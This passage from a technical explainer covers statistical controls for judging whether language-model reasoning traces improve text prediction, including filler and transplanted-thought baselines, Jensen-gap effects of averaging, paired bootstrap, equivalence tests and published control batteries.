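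The refiner never sees the correct answer, so any answer it inserts is one it has worked out, guessed or remembered. It also helped models it hadn't trained with, raising the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 54.1 to 57.4 percent. Some of this improvement could come from partial solutions in the rewritten questions rather than from clearer wording. The refiner is based on Qwen3-4B, and even the smaller Qwen3-1.7B does about as well as Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500 (64.2 and 64.6 percent).

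*Dr. Free* subtracts the strongest shortcut instead of setting a threshold. Its question writer should produce questions that need evidence from several passages. A frozen model computes the average log-probability per token, ℓ, of the correct answer with all the passages in view and with each of several smaller contexts. These are no passage at all, the starting passage, the result of a single search, and each passage on its own. The gain is

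g = ℓ(answer | question, all passages) − max ℓ(answer | question, shortcut)

where the maximum runs over the shortcuts. A question earns this part of the reward only if g is positive, so a question that one passage can answer gets nothing from it. Dr. Free outperformed Dr. Zero by 1.7 to 9.5 points on questions that require several steps, depending on the base model. Qian and colleagues also changed how the questions come about, by starting from chains of linked facts, so the reward isn't responsible for the whole improvement.

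For thoughts, the shortcuts could be the context alone, the context with its most relevant sentence repeated, and the thought's copied phrases without the rest. If a thought gains 0.30 nats and the best shortcut, the repeated sentence, gains 0.22, only 0.08 is left. This comparison is somewhat too strict because the best shortcut is chosen partly by chance. If four shortcuts have no true effect and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the best one will show a gain of about 0.05 on average, and the comparison will understate the thought's real gain by that amount.

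## Combining the controls and measuring them reliably

Each control rules out some explanations for a likelihood gain but not others, so researchers need to run several on the same texts. In the invented experiment below, one scorer with fixed weights predicts the same continuations under six conditions, with scores in nats per token. All the inserted texts have the same number of tokens, and dots pad the instruction where it is too short.

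| Condition | Score | Step | What the step suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | −2.40 | – | – |
| Filler tokens | −2.38 | 0.02 | Extra computation |
| Best fixed instruction | −2.33 | 0.05 | A cue that suits every text |
| Thought transplanted from a text on the same topic | −2.30 | 0.03 | Topic and vocabulary |
| Own thought, words shuffled | −2.26 | 0.04 | Names, numbers and other words specific to this text |
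| Own thought | −2.20 | 0.06 | Grammar and the order of the argument |

The steps add up to the total gain:

0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.20

A thought about another text provides half of this gain. The other 0.10 nats requires the text's own thought, and 0.04 of that remains when the thought's words are shuffled. The last 0.06 is the part most likely to come from reasoning, but it also includes any harm that shuffled prose does to the scorer's predictions. These comparisons don't measure the effect of training, because they all use the same weights. If the untrained weights scored −2.55 without a thought, training would account for a further 0.15 nats.

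### Why the steps are not separate causes

The sum is 0.20 whatever the intermediate conditions are, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. It would stay the same even if one of those conditions used an irrelevant text, such as a soup recipe.

The size of a step also depends on what is already in place. Suppose the scorer reaches −2.18 when it gets both the instruction and the text's own thought. The instruction improves the score by 0.07 nats without the thought but by only 0.02 with it, presumably because the thought supplies most of the same cue.

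*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model wrote out its reasoning, then answered with all, part or none of it in view. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each needs two of ten paragraphs, and MuSiQue, where each needs two to four of twenty.

| Reasoning in view | HotpotQA (% correct) | MuSiQue (% correct) |
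|---|---|---|
| Its own | 48.0 | 29.9 |
| Final line only | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| All but the final line | 42.1 | 21.4 |
| None, with a placeholder | 41.8 | 18.2 |
| None, with an empty field | 37.9 | 16.1 |
| Another question's | 7.2 | 1.1 |

On MuSiQue, the final line adds 11.8 points by itself but 8.5 points after the other lines, so the two parts overlap. On HotpotQA, it adds 4.2 points by itself and 5.9 after the others, which would mean the parts add more together than separately, though with 2,000 questions this difference could be chance. Averaging a part's value over every order in which the parts can be added gives a single figure, the Shapley value. But this needs a score for every combination of parts, and some combinations are impossible because a thought must be present to be shuffled.

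The control in the bottom row of the table, reasoning taken from another question, itself lowers performance. On HotpotQA, the model's own reasoning beats this control by 40.8 points but beats the placeholder by only 6.2. One reason is that models tend to copy the conclusion of the reasoning they are given. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, four Qwen3 models gave that title as their answer in 27.5 to 41.8 percent of cases, even with the full evidence in context.

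If the transplanted thought in the invented experiment had scored −2.50 instead of −2.30, the step to it would have been −0.17 and the next step 0.24. The total would still have been 0.20, which hides the negative step. Reporting every condition's score next to the no-thought score would reveal it. The no-thought score also needs care, because using an empty field instead of the placeholder would have raised the gain on HotpotQA from 6.2 to 10.1 points.

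A control can also do harm that the main measure doesn't detect. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested whether shortening a model's earlier reasoning also shortens what it writes next. Shortening the earlier reasoning cut the later reasoning by a median of 39.2 percent, while a paraphrase of about the original length changed it by only 0.7 percent. The paper doesn't attribute this difference to length alone, because the number of successful runs fell from 68 to 59 out of 69 with the paraphrases.

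### Reading the pattern

The pattern across conditions is usually more informative than the size of any one step. In the table below, "equal" means equal within a margin the researchers chose in advance.

| Result | Reading it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Own thought equals filler, both above no thought | Extra computation is enough | Useful steps and errors in the thought cancel out |
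| Own thought equals the best fixed instruction | Prompt effect | The thought helps some texts and harms others |
| Own thought equals transplanted thought, both above filler | A shared cue about task, style or topic | Both thoughts contain the same correct prediction |
| Own thought equals its shuffled version, both above transplanted | Words specific to the text are enough | The writer needed the steps to find those words |
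| Own thought beats filler but not no thought | Filler does harm, and the thought has no net benefit | The thought helps on hard tokens only |
| Gain over untrained weights, none over trained weights without a thought | Training on the text | Reasoning has spilled over into the no-thought predictions |
| Gain disappears on held-out text | Selection, memorisation or leakage | A sound inference that concerned only the first passage |
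| Own thought beats every control, on held-out text too | The thought conveys something specific about the continuation | It restates the context or recalls a memorised document |

A thought that does no better than its shuffled version can still contain useful information. Chen and colleagues found that removing all letters from a chain of mathematical reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. With all natural language removed and the lines in random order, accuracy was still 83 percent. The model could evidently recover most answers from the remaining numbers and formulas.

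As with truncation curves, averages can hide differences between documents. If thoughts work purely as prompts in half the documents and contain real predictions in the other half, the averages will look like a mild mixture of both in every document.

### One thought or many

A row of dots is the same every time, while a model writes a different thought each time it samples. This makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose the continuation is a single word. Half of the model's thoughts give it a probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.1, while filler always gives it 0.22. The average probability with thoughts is 0.25, which is better than filler. But the average log-probability is worse:

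- single thoughts: ½ (log 0.4 + log 0.1) = −1.61
- filler: log 0.22 = −1.51
- average probability with thoughts: log 0.25 = −1.39

By Jensen's inequality, the average log probability can't exceed the log of the average probability. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that the two are equal only if the probability doesn't vary with the thought. Fixed filler meets this condition, so it incurs no penalty.

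*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the distribution of thoughts the model writes and the same distribution reweighted by how well each thought predicts the answer. In the example, the model writes good and bad thoughts equally often, but the reweighting gives the good ones 0.8 and the bad ones 0.2. The divergence is 0.22 nats, which is the difference between −1.39 and −1.61.

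Averaging the probabilities of several thoughts before taking the logarithm narrows the gap. In the example, the expected score rises as follows:

| Thoughts averaged | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.61 |
| 2 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −1.44 |
| 32 | −1.39 |

Two thoughts are enough to beat filler. The ranking also changed in a real experiment by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who trained Llama on the MATH benchmark with a reward based on the average probability of the answer's tokens. With one thought per problem, the model's average log-probability was −1.08, worse than the −0.97 of the control fine-tuned without thoughts. With 32 thoughts, it was −0.77. The same reversal happened with Llama and Qwen on DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems.

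The average over single thoughts is the right figure for a system that writes one thought and predicts from it, while the logarithm of the average describes a system that combines the predictions from many thoughts.

In long continuations, a single thought can dominate the average. Suppose the scores of different thoughts have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token. Over 400 tokens, a difference of one standard deviation adds up to 20 nats, which gives the better thought about 500 million times as much weight. The average probability over 32 thoughts is then close to the best thought's probability divided by 32. Dividing by 32 lowers the score by only 0.009 nats per token, while the best of 32 thoughts typically scores about 0.10 above the mean. Averaging alone therefore raises the score by about 0.09 nats per token.

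Combining imperfect predictions helps regardless of why they differ, so it would also improve predictions made with transplanted thoughts. A fair comparison uses the same number of thoughts in every condition, and perhaps 32 different fillers instead of one.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turn the averaged probability into a baseline. They want to know how much a thought z conveys about the model's own output o beyond what the prompt x conveys, a quantity called conditional mutual information. With 16 thoughts z₁ to z₁₆ for the same prompt, they estimate it as

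log p(o | x, z) − log [(1/16) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ)]

where z is the thought that preceded o, and then divide by the length of the output. Before this division the estimate can't exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats, because z is one of the 16 thoughts in the average.

This measure would fail if applied unchanged to text prediction. In Anwar and colleagues' setting each thought has its own output, but in text prediction all thoughts about a context share one real continuation. The measure's average over those thoughts is then minus the Jensen gap, so the average can never be positive. In the example, the measure would be 0.47 for the good thoughts, −0.92 for the bad ones and −0.22 on average. The baseline would have to come from thoughts about other contexts, which would make it an averaged transplant. Anwar and colleagues also note that the mutual information is positive when a thought merely contains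 excerpts of the output or explains it after the fact.

### Paired differences, documents and seeds

Scores vary much more with the difficulty of the text than with the condition, so differences between conditions are easier to detect when every condition uses the same documents. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents, but the difference in score between a document's own thought and a shuffled version of it has a standard deviation of only 0.15. If each condition gets its own 100 documents, the standard error of the difference is 0.07, which is larger than a true difference of 0.06. If both conditions use the same 100 documents, the standard error falls to 0.015, a quarter of that difference.

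Passages from one document resemble each other, so 100 documents with 20 passages each provide less information than 2,000 independent passages. If gains within a document have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much as 420 independent passages. An analysis that ignores this would underestimate the standard error by more than half.

The bootstrap can account for this. Researchers draw 100 documents at random with replacement, keep all the passages and thoughts that belong to each, and recompute every step. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. If one transplanted thought is used for many documents, an unusually good or bad donor shifts the results for all of them together, so the procedure should resample the donors too.

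Long documents can also dominate an average. Suppose a thought improves prediction by 0.05 nats per token on a document of 1,000 tokens and by 0.50 on one of 100 tokens. The average over all tokens is 0.09, while the average over the two documents is 0.28. Kwiatkowski and colleagues define both versions for their answers. Researchers should choose one before they see the results, because anyone who sees both numbers first will be tempted to pick the larger.

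Resampling documents captures uncertainty from the choice of texts but not from training. If two training runs give gains of 0.18 and 0.22, the average is 0.20, but the 95 percent interval extends from −0.05 to 0.45 because two runs give a poor estimate of the spread. With five runs and the same standard deviation, the interval would extend only about 0.035 on either side of the average. Controls that require training, such as fine-tuning without thoughts, also need several runs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a spread over two seeds for their models with thoughts on short answers, but none for fine-tuning without thoughts.

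Adding controls also raises the chance of a false positive. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 58 percent. The researchers therefore give more weight to effects that recur across models and settings than to any single comparison.

### When the claim is that nothing differs

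Several rows in the table of patterns depend on two conditions being equal, and a non-significant difference doesn't establish that. Suppose the gain from a text's own thought is 0.01 nats larger than the gain from a transplanted one, with a 90 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.05. The difference isn't significant, but the true value could be 0.05, a quarter of the gain in the invented experiment.

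An equivalence test starts with a margin, for example 0.02 nats, below which a difference would be too small to matter. It then checks separately whether the true difference is above −0.02 and whether it is below 0.02. Both checks pass at the 5 percent level exactly when the entire 90 percent interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02, which is not the case for the interval in the example.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* sampled many solutions to the same problem from each of 25 models, then paired a shorter solution with a longer one that followed the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate, with a 95 percent interval from −1.0 to roughly zero. For five models without reasoning training, they were 0.4 points more accurate, with an interval from −1.6 to 2.3. The two estimates are about equally close to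 zero, but only the interval for the reasoning models stays within a margin of 1.5 points.

These intervals also leave out the uncertainty from using a language model to decide which solutions shared a plan. When a different model did this, the figure for the models without reasoning training changed from 0.4 to −2.4 points, which is outside the original interval.

A null result is convincing only if the measurement would have detected a real difference. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) checked this with a positive control. The experiment was designed to read a model's decision from the same fixed reasoning in two output formats. The experimenters planted a wrong conclusion at the end of the reasoning and required the decision to match it in at least 90 percent of cases. It matched in only 10.3 percent of cases in one format and 50.0 percent in the other, so the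 paper declared the test void. In text prediction, a natural positive control is a thought that states the true next sentence. If this thought hardly changes the score, thoughts in that place or format may not affect the scorer's output, and equal scores would be weak evidence that the conditions don't differ.

### Published batteries

A small set of controls can rule out a common misreading of experiments that cut a model's reasoning short. Cutting alone can't show whether decisions change because content is lost or because the format is disrupted. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, and compares their decisions after full reasoning, after half of it, and after half of it with neutral text in place of the rest. Using the neutral text as a control, it found that the content had a measurable but modest influence.

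*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* combines its same-plan pairs of short and long solutions with two other controls, filler and the removal of numbers. Padding a short solution with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by −2.5 to 4.9 points across six models. Long solutions of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones. When a placeholder replaced every number, the advantage of long over short solutions grew by a median factor of 3.24, and for Qwen3-4B on one set of word problems it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. But a short solution contains little besides its numbers, so removing them damages it far more than a long one. The paper treats this result as a stress test.

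The same-plan pairs avoid this damage because nobody edits the text. For text prediction, one could similarly pair natural thoughts that make the same forecast at different lengths.

Li and colleagues combined a test that removes the reasoning with one that makes it contradict the evidence. They had gpt-oss-20b answer HotpotQA questions either by continuing its own thinking or in a separate request that included the reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy equally in both conditions (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.5 to 1.5). But when the reasoning contradicted the evidence, the model followed the evidence in 24 percent of cases when continuing its own thinking and 78 percent in a separate request. A model can therefore benefit equally from reasoning in two conditions but use it very differently.

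Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, tested thoughts that consist of numerical vectors instead of words. Their battery has four parts. A valid thought should:

- have the same effect on later predictions as the written reasoning it replaces
- keep only the information that the output needs
- differ between questions with different outputs
- reflect the range of outputs the model might give

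For the effect on later predictions, they compare the scorer's next-token probabilities after the written reasoning with those after a replacement T:

R(T) = 1 − D(T) / D(no thought)

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. R is 100 percent for the written reasoning, 0 for no thought, and negative if T moves the predictions further from those made with the written reasoning than omitting the thought would. The controls are random vectors and the thought for another question. The table gives R for two training methods on school-level word problems.

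| Method and model | Own thought (%) | Another question's (%) | Random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 89.0 | 39.9 | 64.2 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 83.8 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
| SIM-CoT, Llama-3.2-1B | 92.2 | 45.8 | 74.1 |
| SIM-CoT, GPT-2 | 76.5 | 38.6 | 10.1 |

For CODI, the choice of control determines which model seems to have more specific thoughts. The specific part of the effect is 24.8 points for Llama and 67.5 for GPT-2 when measured against random vectors, but 49.1 for Llama and 28.3 for GPT-2 when measured against another question's thought. Random vectors also recover most of the effect in Llama, so using only a no-thought control would have credited the thoughts with much of the effect that meaningless input can also produce.

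The three methods that need no training failed all four parts. With 128 steps of Soft Thinking, one of these methods, Llama-3.1-8B's own thoughts recovered 2.1 percent, while thoughts from another question recovered 6.5 percent and random vectors recovered 17.1 percent. Thoughts can also be specific without being useful, as in CoLaR, a third trained method. Its thoughts distinguished between questions in 99.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 95.4 percent for a numerical summary of the question alone, but R was only 2.1 percent.

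R measures agreement with the model's prediction after its own written reasoning, so a vector that perfectly reproduced the effect of bad reasoning would score 100 percent. For text prediction, the measure would have to be the probability of the real continuation instead.
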